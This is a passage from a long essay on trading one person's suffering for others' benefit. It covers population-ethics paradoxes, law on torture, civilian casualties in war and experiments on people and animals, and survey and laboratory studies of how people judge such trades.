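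McMahan therefore considers a Weak Asymmetry, on which happy lives count, but for less. If they count at a tenth of their value, the colony's 999 good lives are worth 999 × 5 = 4,995, still well over 1,000. But then creating enough happy people would matter more than saving the life of someone who already exists, which he finds very hard to believe. He suspects that only the full Asymmetry fits our strongest convictions, though he sees little prospect of justifying it.

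Totalists have a further problem, because the 999 lives don't have to be very good. If each were worth only 1.01 units, the total would still be positive, at about +9. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has studied a larger version of this trade, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Compare two populations:

| Population | Lives | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at +100 | 1 trillion |
| Z | 10 billion at −100, and 3 trillion at +1 | 2 trillion |

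In population A, everyone has an excellent life. In population Z, the same number of people have terrible lives, and everyone else has a life barely worth living. Totalists must say that Z is better if it has enough of these marginal lives, however excellent the lives in A and however many terrible lives there are in Z. This conclusion is worse than Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in which nobody's life is bad.

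Under a lexical threshold, no number of marginal lives could make up for one tortured life. This would block the trade, but Mogensen's proof shows what such a threshold implies about extinction. Arrhenius (2009) proves in *One more axiological impossibility theorem* that no way of ranking populations can avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion and also satisfy a few other conditions that look hard to deny. One of these conditions is that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other.

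Ranking populations by their average well-being seems to avoid the problem, since the average in A is 100 and the average in Z is below 1. But Spears and Budolfson (2018), in *Why the repugnant conclusion is inescapable*, argue that all the leading theories imply the Very Repugnant Conclusion, including this one. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, explain that the usual definitions leave out cases in which there are also people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose 1,000 such people already exist, each at −10. We can add 10 excellent lives at +100, which raises the average to

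(−10,000 + 1,000) / 1,010 ≈ −8.9.

Or we can add 10 terrible lives at −100 and 10,000 lives at +1, which raises it to

(−10,000 − 1,000 + 10,000) / 11,010 ≈ −0.09.

The second choice is better when judged by average welfare. Spears and Budolfson conclude that escaping the repugnant conclusion should not be a main goal of population ethics, because no theory escapes it in every case.

The theories don't all fail it equally often, though. Totalists must prefer Z to A whoever else exists, while averagists must make such a choice only when everyone else is doing badly. This is a reason to think that totalists have the bigger problem here, but not a reason to adopt averagism, which has a worse defect in the same kind of world. If the existing people are at −10, adding someone at −5 raises the average, so averagism implies that creating a person whose life is nothing but misery would be an improvement.

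## Which trades of suffering for benefit does the law allow?

The law allows people to cause suffering for a larger good in some areas but not others. An interrogator may never torture a prisoner, but a commander may order an attack that he expects to kill civilians, and a scientist may cause severe pain to a monkey.

### Torture

Article 2(2) of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* (1984) provides that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war and any other public emergency, "may be invoked as a justification of torture". The article sets no level of benefit above which torture is allowed, so it makes the absolutist view law.

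Article 1 defines torture narrowly, so the ban covers less than it seems to. Torture is severe physical or mental pain that someone inflicts intentionally, with an official's involvement or consent, for a purpose such as getting information, punishing or intimidating. Pain that arises only from lawful punishment doesn't count, and neither does pain that officials foresee but don't intend. The definition therefore comes close to including the distinction between means and side effect. Article 16 also requires states to prevent lesser cruelty, but the clause that rules out exceptional circumstances as a justification mentions only torture. The European Convention on Human Rights bans inhuman and degrading treatment just as absolutely as torture, which mattered in the best-known case.

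In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen suffocated the eleven-year-old son of a Frankfurt family and demanded a million euros for his return. The police arrested him after he collected the ransom, and he told them that other kidnappers were holding the boy. The deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, feared that the boy was dying of hunger and cold. His heads of department objected, but he ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain and, if necessary, to have a specialist inflict it under medical supervision. After about ten minutes Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body.

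Daschner had a stronger case than most people who appeal to the ticking bomb, since his captive was guilty and ten minutes of fear were enough to make him talk. A Frankfurt court still rejected his defence of necessity, holding that the protection of human dignity allows no balancing. It convicted both policemen but gave them suspended fines, €3,600 for the officer and €10,800 for Daschner. In *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the two men had been trying to save a child, but held that the ban on ill-treatment applies "even in circumstances where the life of an individual is at risk". It classed the threat as inhuman treatment rather than torture, and criticized the fines as "almost token" and too light to deter anyone.

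According to Strasbourg Observers (2020), the legal scholar Steven Greer thought the case showed how a flawed reading of a fundamental norm can lead to injustice, which he called "legal fetishism". One argument for his side is that the boy, had he been alive, would have been suffering inhuman treatment too, so the ban would have protected the kidnapper and left the boy to suffer. The court's position makes sense if a state's duty not to inflict such treatment is stricter than its duty to rescue people from it. This applies Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties to governments.

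After the police had broken the rule, the trial court did some weighing of its own. It excluded everything Gäfgen had told investigators before his trial, but admitted the body and the autopsy as evidence after balancing the threat against the seriousness of a child's murder. Gäfgen confessed again in court. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment* notes that the European judges considered his trial fair. An absolute ban with light penalties leaves room for a police chief who privately believes in thresholds to act on that belief, because he might think saving a child's life is worth a suspended fine.

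### What the Israeli court left open

In the 1990s Israel's security service shook suspects, made them crouch on the tips of their toes, and tied them to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads while loud music played. It relied on the commission of inquiry whose reasoning Moore had examined, which had approved "a moderate degree of physical pressure". In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999, Versa's translation), the Supreme Court ruled that the service had no authority to use these methods, and that the bans on torture and on cruel or degrading treatment are absolute, with "no room for balancing".

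The state also argued that the service could use force when a bomb was about to go off, because Israeli criminal law excuses otherwise criminal acts that are immediately necessary to prevent serious harm. The court was willing to assume that an investigator who had used force to save lives could raise this necessity defence if prosecuted, even if the bomb was set to explode weeks later, as long as the act was needed at once. But it refused to let the government write rules for interrogations on this basis, because the defence covers an improvised reaction to an unforeseen event. If the state wanted such rules, parliament would have to pass a law, and the court took no position on whether it should.

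This separates what officials may do from whether a court should punish them for doing it. Someone can consistently support a ban without exceptions and still want judges to be merciful to a person who broke it under terrible pressure. The state, however, had argued that breaking the ban would be right, and that society should encourage it as the lesser evil. The necessity defence can rest on mercy or on the view that the act was right, and the court did not have to choose between them.

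In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), the Supreme Court of Israel held that the necessity defence covered interrogators who had used what the state calls "special means" on a suspect, even though nobody knew when an attack would take place. In 2012 they suspected Firas Tbeish, a Hamas member, of knowing where the group had hidden more than ten weapons, and they used the special means after a week of questioning failed. He then told them about hidden weapons, and his information helped get another man to confess to planning a kidnapping. Tbeish said the interrogators had beaten him, bent him over a chair and shaken him until he passed out. They denied most of this, and the judges, who had heard in private what the special means were, did not accept his account.

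A weapons store with no known date of use is a much less immediate threat than a bomb about to explode. The interrogators' response was also less improvised than the judges had envisaged in 1999, since the service now has internal guidelines on consulting superiors during an interrogation. The state said its interrogators had relied on the defence in only a tiny percentage of cases. In November 2025 the UN committee that monitors the Convention criticized both the defence and the undisclosed special means. According to Scoop's *UN Committee Against Torture Publishes Findings On Albania, Argentina, Bahrain And Israel* (2025), the committee was also deeply concerned about reports of a *de facto* state policy of widespread torture, which had intensified since October 2023. Those reports describe what absolutists fear will happen once officials expect the law to excuse them, though they don't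 establish that the defence caused the abuse.

### Civilians in war

The law of war forbids soldiers to attack civilians deliberately, whatever the attack would achieve, but it sometimes permits them to kill civilians as a side effect. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In their study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude that this rule applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The International Committee of the Red Cross adds that incidental harm is lawful only if the attackers also took all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce it.

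The rule resembles the doctrine of double effect, but only a concrete advantage counts, such as destroying a gun position. A commander can't add the value of winning the war to every strike. Soldiers fighting an unjust war have the same permission as their opponents, so a commander doesn't have to show that his side deserves to win.

German Colonel Georg Klein's decision in Afghanistan shows how the comparison works. On 4 September 2009 he ordered an airstrike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked and that were stuck in a riverbed near Kunduz. Many of the people around them were civilians taking free fuel. Geneuss's *Criminal Responsibility for the 2009 “Kunduz Airstrike”* gives a toll of up to 142 dead, most of them civilians. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Colonel Georg Klein* gives at least 91 dead, and JURIST's *Europe rights court* (2021) gives an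 estimated 80 civilian deaths.

On any of these figures, it is hard to see how destroying two tankers could have been worth it. But a commander has to compare the harm and benefit he expects beforehand, not the actual outcome. DW's *Kunduz airstrike* (2010) reports that prosecutors closed the case because neither Klein nor the officers with him were in a position to know that civilians were still there. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Not prosecuting a Colonel and a Master Sergeant of the Bundeswehr* (2015) found no constitutional concerns with ending the investigation, and the European Court of Human Rights found in 2021 that Germany had investigated sufficiently. None of these decisions meant that destroying two tankers could justify 80 civilian deaths.

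The comparison also depends heavily on how a commander treats doubt. Suppose he thinks there is a 90 percent chance that only fighters are present and a 10 percent chance that 90 civilians are with them. If he multiplies, he expects 0.1 × 90 = 9 civilian deaths and has to weigh them against the military advantage. If he considers only the most likely outcome, he expects none. A commander who doesn't look closely will find it easier to conclude that no civilians are there, so the duty to take precautions matters as much as the comparison.

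Critics mostly object to the word "excessive". Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so they cannot be weighed on a scale, though Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, calls that image tempting. At a 2007 training course for American military lawyers, a panel of experts could not agree on what counts as excessive, with answers ranging from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was merely unreasonable. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes disproportionate attacks a war crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive, so borderline cases rarely lead to punishment.

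Armies therefore set numerical limits. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, on the day of the Hamas attack in October 2023, the Israeli military authorized officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said it had followed the law. A fixed limit is easier to follow than a vague standard, but it can't replace the legal test, because 20 deaths may be excessive when the target is a junior fighter but not when it is a missile launcher. Article 51 also applies to each attack separately and sets no limit on total civilian deaths, so a thousand attacks could each pass the test and together kill 20,000 civilians.

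### Experiments on people

In 1942 and 1943 doctors at the Dachau concentration camp put prisoners in tanks of ice water to learn how to revive German airmen who had come down in cold seas. Dozens of the prisoners died. When American judges at Nuremberg tried doctors for these and other experiments, the defence argued that a state at war may sacrifice individuals for the community. The judges rejected this argument, and their 1947 judgment included ten conditions for experiments, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential."

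The Nuremberg Code requires more than the volunteer's consent. The experiment must promise results that benefit society and that researchers can't get another way, and its risk must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. Even if the volunteer consents and the experiment could lead to a cure, nobody may run it if there is reason beforehand to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," when the physicians also experiment on themselves.

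The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024, has the same structure. The goals of research "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants". But the Declaration also allows doctors to do research on people only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to them. A person in a study that can't help them always gives something up for others, but the two statements are consistent if the protections of the individual come first and the weighing applies only to studies that respect them. The 2024 version adds that these principles still hold in public health emergencies, so it has no exception for catastrophes. The Declaration isn't a law, but many national rules follow it.

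People who can't consent get more protection. Under the 2024 text, researchers may include them only if the study is likely to benefit them personally or involves no more than minimal risk and burden. This would have stopped the experiments at Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, where researchers deliberately infected some children with hepatitis starting in the 1950s. The researchers had parents' permission and argued that most of the children would have caught the disease there anyway. But the risk was more than minimal, and the likelihood of infection was a reason to clean up the institution.

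Scientists still deliberately infect volunteers in human challenge trials. In 2021 British researchers put a small dose of the virus that causes Covid-19 into the noses of 36 healthy people aged 18 to 29. Killingley and colleagues (2022) reported in Nature Medicine that 18 of the 34 people they analysed became infected. None became seriously ill, although most of the infected lost some of their sense of smell, in a few cases for months. Supporters had hoped such trials would speed up the first vaccines, but regulators had already authorized several by then. The trial mostly produced knowledge about how the infection develops, a smaller benefit that could still justify a small risk.

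The rules on research conflict with utilitarianism when the risk is large. Suppose 100 informed volunteers each accept a 1 percent risk of death in a trial that will save 1,000 other people by bringing a vaccine forward. A utilitarian would approve the trial, since it would kill one volunteer on average. Under the Nuremberg Code, the researchers would have to worry about the roughly 63 percent chance of at least one death, and an ethics committee would almost certainly refuse. The refusal is hard to defend because the usual objection, that the victim didn't consent, doesn't apply. Its defenders can say that volunteers often misunderstand risks and that people would stop trusting doctors who ran such trials, but these are consequentialist reasons, and they would be weaker if the volunteers were experts.

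### Experiments on animals

Nozick described, without fully endorsing, a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". European law comes fairly close to it. Directive 2010/63, which protects live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, requires an authority to approve each scientific project that uses them and to assess whether their suffering "is justified by the expected outcome taking into account ethical considerations". The outcome may benefit people, other animals or the environment. Consent plays no part, and scientists openly use the animals as means to an end.

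The weighing comes after other requirements. Researchers must use a method without live animals if European law recognizes one, use as few animals as they can, and cause as little pain as possible. The last two aims can conflict, since using one animal five times harms fewer animals but harms that one more. The directive therefore limits reuse, and researchers generally may not reuse an animal that has been through a severe procedure. These limits address how suffering is spread among animals, as well as how much of it there is.

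Authorities classify each procedure as non-recovery, mild, moderate or severe. The directive's examples of severe procedures include toxicity tests in which the animals die and electric shocks that they can't escape. Article 15(2) prohibits procedures involving severe pain, suffering or distress that is "likely to be long-lasting and cannot be ameliorated". Severe pain that is brief, or that drugs can relieve, falls outside the ban and can be weighed against the benefits in the ordinary way. The ban resembles a lexical threshold, but Article 55(3) lets a member state provisionally allow a banned procedure "for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons". The state must then inform the European Commission, which can authorize the measure for a limited time or make the state revoke it.

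The Commission's statistics for the early 2020s record roughly eight to ten million uses of animals a year, and scientists reported about a tenth of them as severe. Recent reforms have mainly tried to replace animals rather than change how authorities weigh their suffering. In April 2025 the American drug regulator, the FDA, announced a plan to phase out animal testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of modern medicines. Britain, which kept rules based on the directive after leaving the EU, published a strategy for replacing animals in science in November 2025. The Commission planned a roadmap for 2026 towards ending animal tests of chemical safety.

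In 2008 the city of Bremen refused to renew the neuroscientist Andreas Kreiter's permit to study the brains of macaques, because it thought the gain in knowledge didn't justify the animals' suffering. German law already required authorities to weigh the two. In 2012 the city's higher administrative court sided with Kreiter, finding that the strain on the monkeys was moderate at most, and in 2014 the Federal Administrative Court let the decision stand. The research was expected to produce basic knowledge about how brains process what the eyes see, with no particular treatment in prospect. If such knowledge can outweigh moderate suffering, few competent projects will fail the test.

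### Using, consenting and adding up

| Area | May the plan work through the suffering? | Does consent matter? | Which benefits count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | No | No | None |
| Attacks in war | Not for civilians | Nobody asks them | Military advantage |
| Research on people | Yes | Required, but not enough | Knowledge and health, below a limit on risk |
| Research on animals | Yes | Impossible | Knowledge, health and the environment, below a ceiling that has an exception |

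The Daschner and Klein cases show how little these rules depend on total harm and benefit. Daschner was convicted for frightening a murderer for ten minutes, while prosecutors closed the case against Klein, who had ordered a strike that killed scores of people. Klein's ignorance that civilians were present explains part of the difference, but the law would have let him go ahead even if he had expected a few civilian deaths, provided they were not excessive. This may seem absurd to someone who thinks death is worse than ten minutes of fear. A defender of the law can answer that Gäfgen was handcuffed and the threat was meant to break his will, whereas Klein's plan did not require anything from the civilians. Deontologists draw the same distinction, and people who reject it in philosophy have the same reasons to reject it in law.

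Consent can make an experiment lawful that would otherwise be assault, but it can't make torture lawful. The German code of criminal procedure, quoted in the Gäfgen judgment, forbids abusive interrogation even if the suspect agrees to it. This is probably because a prisoner's agreement means little when he can't leave, whereas the Nuremberg Code requires that research volunteers be free to quit.

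None of these rules would permit the base case, where the only benefit is pleasure. Pleasure is not a military advantage, and the directive's list of purposes doesn't include entertainment. But Spain and parts of France allow bullfights, which fall outside the directive. The spectacle depends on the bull's suffering, and the law doesn't require anyone to show that the crowd's enjoyment outweighs it.

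## What do people judge, and do, when offered such a trade?

The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman put something close to the base case to 14 people in a pilot study, which Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) describe in *Population ethical intuitions*. Participants imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, and in the other, it would give ten people a minute each. Nobody was willing to press it. The researchers then asked how much pleasure would change their minds. In the first version, the lowest figure anyone gave was 800 minutes. In the second, all but one said no number of people would be enough.

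Limited aggregation can't explain that last answer. Each beneficiary would gain a minute about as intense as the victim's minute of suffering, so the benefits were not too small to count. The participants may have thought, like Ryder, that one person's pleasure never makes up for another's pain. But Rozin and Royzman asked what they would do, not which outcome was better, so they may instead have thought the outcome better and still refused to bring it about. A pilot with 14 people and an imaginary button can't show which explanation is right.

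### How happy does a world have to be?

Caviola and colleagues asked people to judge outcomes rather than acts, in nine online experiments with 5,776 Americans. In the first, which had 474 participants, one group imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love, while the rest feel as if they are being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was 76 percent, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

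The other group imagined that everyone in the world was happy some of the time and unhappy the rest. On average, they wanted people to be happy 75 percent of the time. So participants demanded about the same ratio whether the happiness went to the sufferers or to other people. This is in mild tension with Rawls and Nozick's view that happiness can compensate for suffering within a life but not between lives. But they objected to making one person suffer for others, and the experiment didn't require participants to approve of that.

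A utilitarian might also ask for 76 percent, because torture is probably worse than falling in love is good. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore introduced a scale running from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. They varied how intense the two feelings were for 356 people:

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required |
|---|---|---|
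| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% |

These averages don't fit a simple sum of happiness and unhappiness. If 18 percent of people are at −100, the other 82 percent must average about +22 to balance them, but the scale described +1 as very mild happiness. The third row is off in the other direction. If 62 percent of people are at +100, they outweigh the other 38 percent even if all of those are at −100, and these people were only mildly unhappy. Participants seem to have mostly compared the numbers of happy and unhappy people, with a small adjustment for intensity.

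In a third experiment, with 278 people, the researchers stipulated that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that the inhabitants themselves would consider an hour of each, taken together, neither good nor bad. The average share of happiness required fell to 62 percent of people, or 60 percent of each person's time. But the most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants answered 50 or 51. More than a third therefore accepted the base case's assumption that a unit of happiness cancels a unit of suffering, and the average was higher because others did not.

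The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate published research, commissioned two reviews of these experiments, which David Reinstein summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reviewer, the economist Stijn Bruers, suspected that the apparent priority for suffering came from the wording. The researchers had asked how many happy people would make a world positive overall, but not how many unhappy people would make it negative. Someone might call a world good only if at least 62 percent of people are happy, call it bad only if at least 62 percent are unhappy, and be unsure about everything in between. That person would give the average answer while weighing happiness and suffering equally. The other reviewer, who was anonymous, objected to reporting averages as what "people believe", since an average of very different moral positions may not match anyone's view.

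### Creating people, and misreading totals

Caviola and colleagues also asked 157 people to imagine a million people in a neutral state and then add one more, either at +100 or at −100. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding the happy person scored 5.1 on average and adding the miserable person 3.1, so the two ratings were about equally far from the midpoint. Another 369 people imagined adding someone to an empty world or to one with 10 billion neutral inhabitants. Their ratings were further from the midpoint for the empty world, but ratings for the happy and the miserable person were again about equally far from it.

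Philosophers often treat the procreation asymmetry as common sense, but these participants did not share it. Neither did most people in an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 percent thought that the prospects of happiness and of suffering were both relevant to the decision, and only 15 percent thought that suffering alone was. Spears's question is closer to what philosophers mean, since the asymmetry concerns our reasons for creating people. Someone can think that an additional happy person makes the world better and still deny that this gives anyone a reason to have a child. Bruers expected the answers to change with the alternatives offered, for example if participants had first learned about the repugnant conclusion.

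When Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare whole civilizations, the answers depended heavily on averages. Participants tended to prefer a civilization with 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to one with only the first 1,000, even though the researchers had stipulated that lives below zero were not worth living. The larger civilization has more misery but a slightly better average. Asked in general terms, participants tended to say that it was bad for unhappy people to come into existence, even if they were less unhappy than the average. Telling participants to think long and hard made them give somewhat more weight to totals.

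Many participants had trouble with totals. In another experiment, 825 people compared a civilization of 4,000 people at +60 with one of 6,000 people at +40, or civilizations of the same sizes at −60 and −40. The totals are equal in each pair (240,000 or −240,000), but only 47 percent of participants recognized this. When asked for the first civilization's total, 35 percent of those comparing happy civilizations got it right, and 26 percent of those comparing unhappy ones. More than a third of participants gave the level of a single person instead. In a later experiment, the researchers excluded 159 of the 622 people recruited because they did not know that someone at zero feels neither good nor bad. Ninety-six of them thought such a person would be extremely unhappy.

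Such answers are not close to random, though the anonymous reviewer wondered whether they were, and whether they express moral intuitions at all, because the researchers had forced people to use a utilitarian scale. Random answers would have clustered around the middle of the scale, but participants consistently preferred the better average, including those who had calculated everything correctly. Still, the confusion is a good reason not to make much of small differences, such as that between 62 and 65 percent.

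### Lives saved for each life taken

Trades between lives are easier to understand. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, described a man who can save people from a terrorist attack by a plan that requires a bystander's death. Each of 110 people read one version and rated how confident they were that he should or should not go ahead:

| Plan | Share in favour |
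|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 80% |
| Take a 2% risk of killing 1 to save 2 | 82% |

The first two plans each save one more life than they take, but people judged them very differently. When 135 other people considered killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20, or 100 to save 200, the shares in favour were 49, 48 and 59 percent, and the differences were not statistically significant. The samples were too small to rule out a slight effect of the net number of lives saved, but any such effect must be much weaker than that of the ratio of lives saved to lives taken.

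Ryazanov and colleagues concluded that the judgements fit threshold deontology better than either consequentialism or absolutism. If everyone were a utilitarian or an absolutist, the three plans with a certain death would have had about equal support, because each saves more people than it kills. Instead, support rose by 53 points, so roughly half of the participants must have been willing to kill at some ratios but not at others. But each person read only one plan, so the study did not observe anyone's own threshold. Utilitarians who doubted that the plan would work might also have been more confident when more lives were at stake.

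In a further experiment, Bob can fire a rocket to stop a missile that will hit an occupied house, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field below. About 80 percent of participants said he should kill 1 to save 2, against 49 percent for the plan in the terrorist story. Ryazanov and colleagues suggested that people are more willing to act when a story has concrete details. But the terrorist plan also works only if the bystander dies, whereas the rocket would stop the missile just as well over an empty field, so the result may reflect the difference between killing as a means and killing as a side effect. The result is also a problem for Kamm. Her principle forbids using the bomb whose fragments kill a passer-by, yet most participants said Bob should fire the rocket, which is a very similar case.

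Ryazanov and colleagues then varied the risks in the missile story, with 616 people in one experiment and 603 in another. Participants judged a 1 percent chance of killing 100 people much as they judged killing one person for certain. They cared far more about whether the benefit was certain. When the missile was sure to hit, 84 percent favoured firing the rocket, but 40 percent did when the missile had only a 1 percent chance of hitting and would kill a hundred times as many people. Many people therefore seem to reject causing certain harm for a small chance of saving many lives, even when this saves as many lives on average as a certain benefit would.

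### Five mice and one mouse

People may be wrong about what they would do in such cases. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, therefore gave students at Ghent University in Belgium a choice that seemed real. Each student entered a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine delivered no shocks, but the students learned this only afterwards.

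Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 84 percent pressed the button. Of 83 others who only read a description, 66 percent said they would. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that emotional reactions lead people to refuse to harm one for the sake of several, while deliberate reasoning leads them to accept it. On that theory, the sight of live mice should have made refusals more common, but the students who saw the mice refused less often.

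The students had also rated ten invented dilemmas, such as the trolley cases. These ratings predicted what students said they would do about the imaginary mice, but not what they did in the laboratory. Students who had favoured sacrificing the few were, however, less uncomfortable with their laboratory choice and had fewer doubts about it.

Critics writing in the same journal gave good reasons to be cautious about this. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in the other do not establish that the links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study had too few participants for this test. Plunkett and Greene combined the students' ratings in another way and found a weak link to the real choice. They also thought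 that researchers use trolley cases to learn how people think, not to predict who will press a button. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) also defended invented dilemmas, on the grounds that few people ever face such a choice but many judge those who do.

Two other limits matter more for the question of suffering. The first is that students, on average, put the chance that no shock would come at 55 percent, so many of them were pressing a button they half believed did nothing. Bostyn and colleagues found the same results when they left out the most sceptical students. The second is that the victims were mice. People may weigh mice against each other as utilitarians do and still believe that humans have rights against such treatment, the combination Nozick described. Bostyn and colleagues argue that people treat animals much as they treat human outsiders, but this is not enough to show that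 they would press the button if the victims were human.

### Shocking one person to spare two

The same laboratory later used human volunteers and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, by Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024), 438 people could either let two volunteers receive a painful but safe shock or direct it to a third volunteer. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later version of the paper, adds a second study, for a total of 794 participants.

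Participants answered questions about imaginary dilemmas two weeks before they came to the laboratory. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn says these answers had only a "very modest" connection with what people did, while the later paper calls the prediction moderate. It made no significant difference whether participants had to walk up to the third volunteer and press a button on their shoulder or could act from a distance. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports that people who feel physically closer to a potential victim are less willing to sacrifice them. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since feeling close to someone may not be the same as standing beside them.

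After watching the volunteers receive the shocks, each participant faced the same choice again, and 35 percent of the original 438 switched. Bostyn writes that people's first decision did not predict their second. This can be true even though 65 percent repeated their choice, if one option was much more popular. For example, if 77 percent of people chose it each time, regardless of their earlier choice, about 65 percent (0.77² + 0.23²) would repeat their choice by chance.

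Those who switched mostly wanted to spread the pain fairly. Over two rounds, always redirecting the shock causes two shocks, both to the same person. Never redirecting it allows four, two for each member of the pair. Switching leads to three, one for each volunteer. People who switched therefore accepted one more shock than necessary to share the pain equally. A utilitarian who counts only pain would object, but a consequentialist who values a fair spread could agree, and so could a deontologist who thinks nobody should have to bear everyone else's burden twice.

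Participants also gave reasons that philosophers rarely discuss. Some thought pain was easier to bear in company, and the third person would have to suffer alone. If they were right, two shared shocks might be less bad than one solitary shock, and a utilitarian should leave the machine alone. Others said fate had decided who sat where, and they did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim.

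The three volunteers had agreed to take part, so the experiment could not test whether people would hurt someone who had refused. It also could not test large ratios or severe pain. As in the mouse study, the trade was pain for pain, not pain for pleasure.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced pain with money. He told 301 people online that a trolley was about to destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses, and that they could divert it onto a track with a different number of bonuses. In the six versions where both tracks held bonuses, but in unequal numbers, about 87 percent of people chose the smaller loss every time. All 301 had answered questions about imaginary trolleys four or five years earlier, and those who made utilitarian choices then were more likely to make them in this study. This is better evidence than the mouse study gave that answers to imaginary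 cases predict real choices, but only one-dollar bonuses were at stake.

None of these people stood to gain from the harm they did. In a 2012 experiment that Bostyn and colleagues cite, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people were more willing to harm others for money when the situation was real than when it was imaginary. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry about self-serving reasoning and suggests that people may underestimate how willing they are to hurt someone when they would profit.

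### Other countries, and philosophers

Most of these participants were Americans or Belgian students. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) summarizes a study by Awad and colleagues, who put the switch, loop and footbridge cases to people in 42 countries. People in every country ranked the three cases in the same order of acceptability, but people in Eastern countries were less likely than people in Western countries to approve of sacrificing the one. Bago and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in 45 countries. A review of 14 earlier studies had found mixed evidence of cultural differences.

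The 2025 study compared English and Chinese participants. Both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push the man, and the Chinese participants were less willing than the English to flip the switch. Whether the train would kill people or injure them without life-changing consequences made no difference to willingness to act. That matters for the base case, because philosophers usually defend the distinction between means and side effect with cases of killing. If people judge injuries in the same way, they are probably not reacting only to the finality of death.

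People also sometimes say they would do what they think is wrong. In a study by Kurzban and colleagues, 52.5 percent said they would sacrifice the one, and 65.7 percent said doing so would be wrong. These add up to 118 percent, so at least 18 percent must have said both. What people say they would do therefore doesn't reliably show even what they themselves think is right.

Professional philosophers disagree about the theories more than about the cases. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers polled about 1,800 philosophers. In the trolley case, 63 percent favoured turning the trolley and 13 percent opposed it. In the footbridge case, 22 percent favoured pushing and 56 percent opposed it. The rest were undecided or gave other answers. About 32 percent leaned towards deontology, 31 percent towards consequentialism and 37 percent towards virtue ethics, which bases morality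 on good character. More philosophers leaned towards consequentialism than favoured pushing, as one would expect if some consequentialists follow Hare or Hooker. The survey had no question about whether it is right to make one person suffer so that others can be happier.

### Can a survey be evidence about what is right?

Ryazanov and colleagues accept that an act isn't permissible just because most people think it is. They rely on a method that Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our general principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. A judgement about a case is evidence for or against a principle, but we may reject the judgement if the principle is plausible enough.

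Surveys are most useful when a philosopher's argument rests on a claim about what almost everyone thinks. McMahan says that most of us believe in the procreation asymmetry, but the results from Caviola and Spears give reason to doubt that most people do. Thomson's claim that people distinguish the surgeon from the tram driver is better supported, because people in dozens of countries draw a similar distinction between the footbridge and switch cases.

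Smart would not have cared much about either result, since a survey can only measure how many people share the feelings he distrusts. Evidence about why people have those feelings could change his mind, or his opponents' minds. A judgement deserves less trust if it changes with something everyone agrees is irrelevant, such as whether the question asks about a good world or a bad one, and more trust if it survives careful thought. But the experiments on reflection are hard to interpret. People who followed the instruction to think hard may have paid more attention to totals because they had noticed a mistake, or only because they took the instruction as a hint to do arithmetic.

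Some of the judgements also contradict each other. Of the participants who compared miserable civilizations, 35 percent tended to prefer adding 1,000 miserable lives when this raised average welfare, but also said in general terms that adding such lives was bad. At least one of these answers must be mistaken, and we can't tell which by counting how many people support each.

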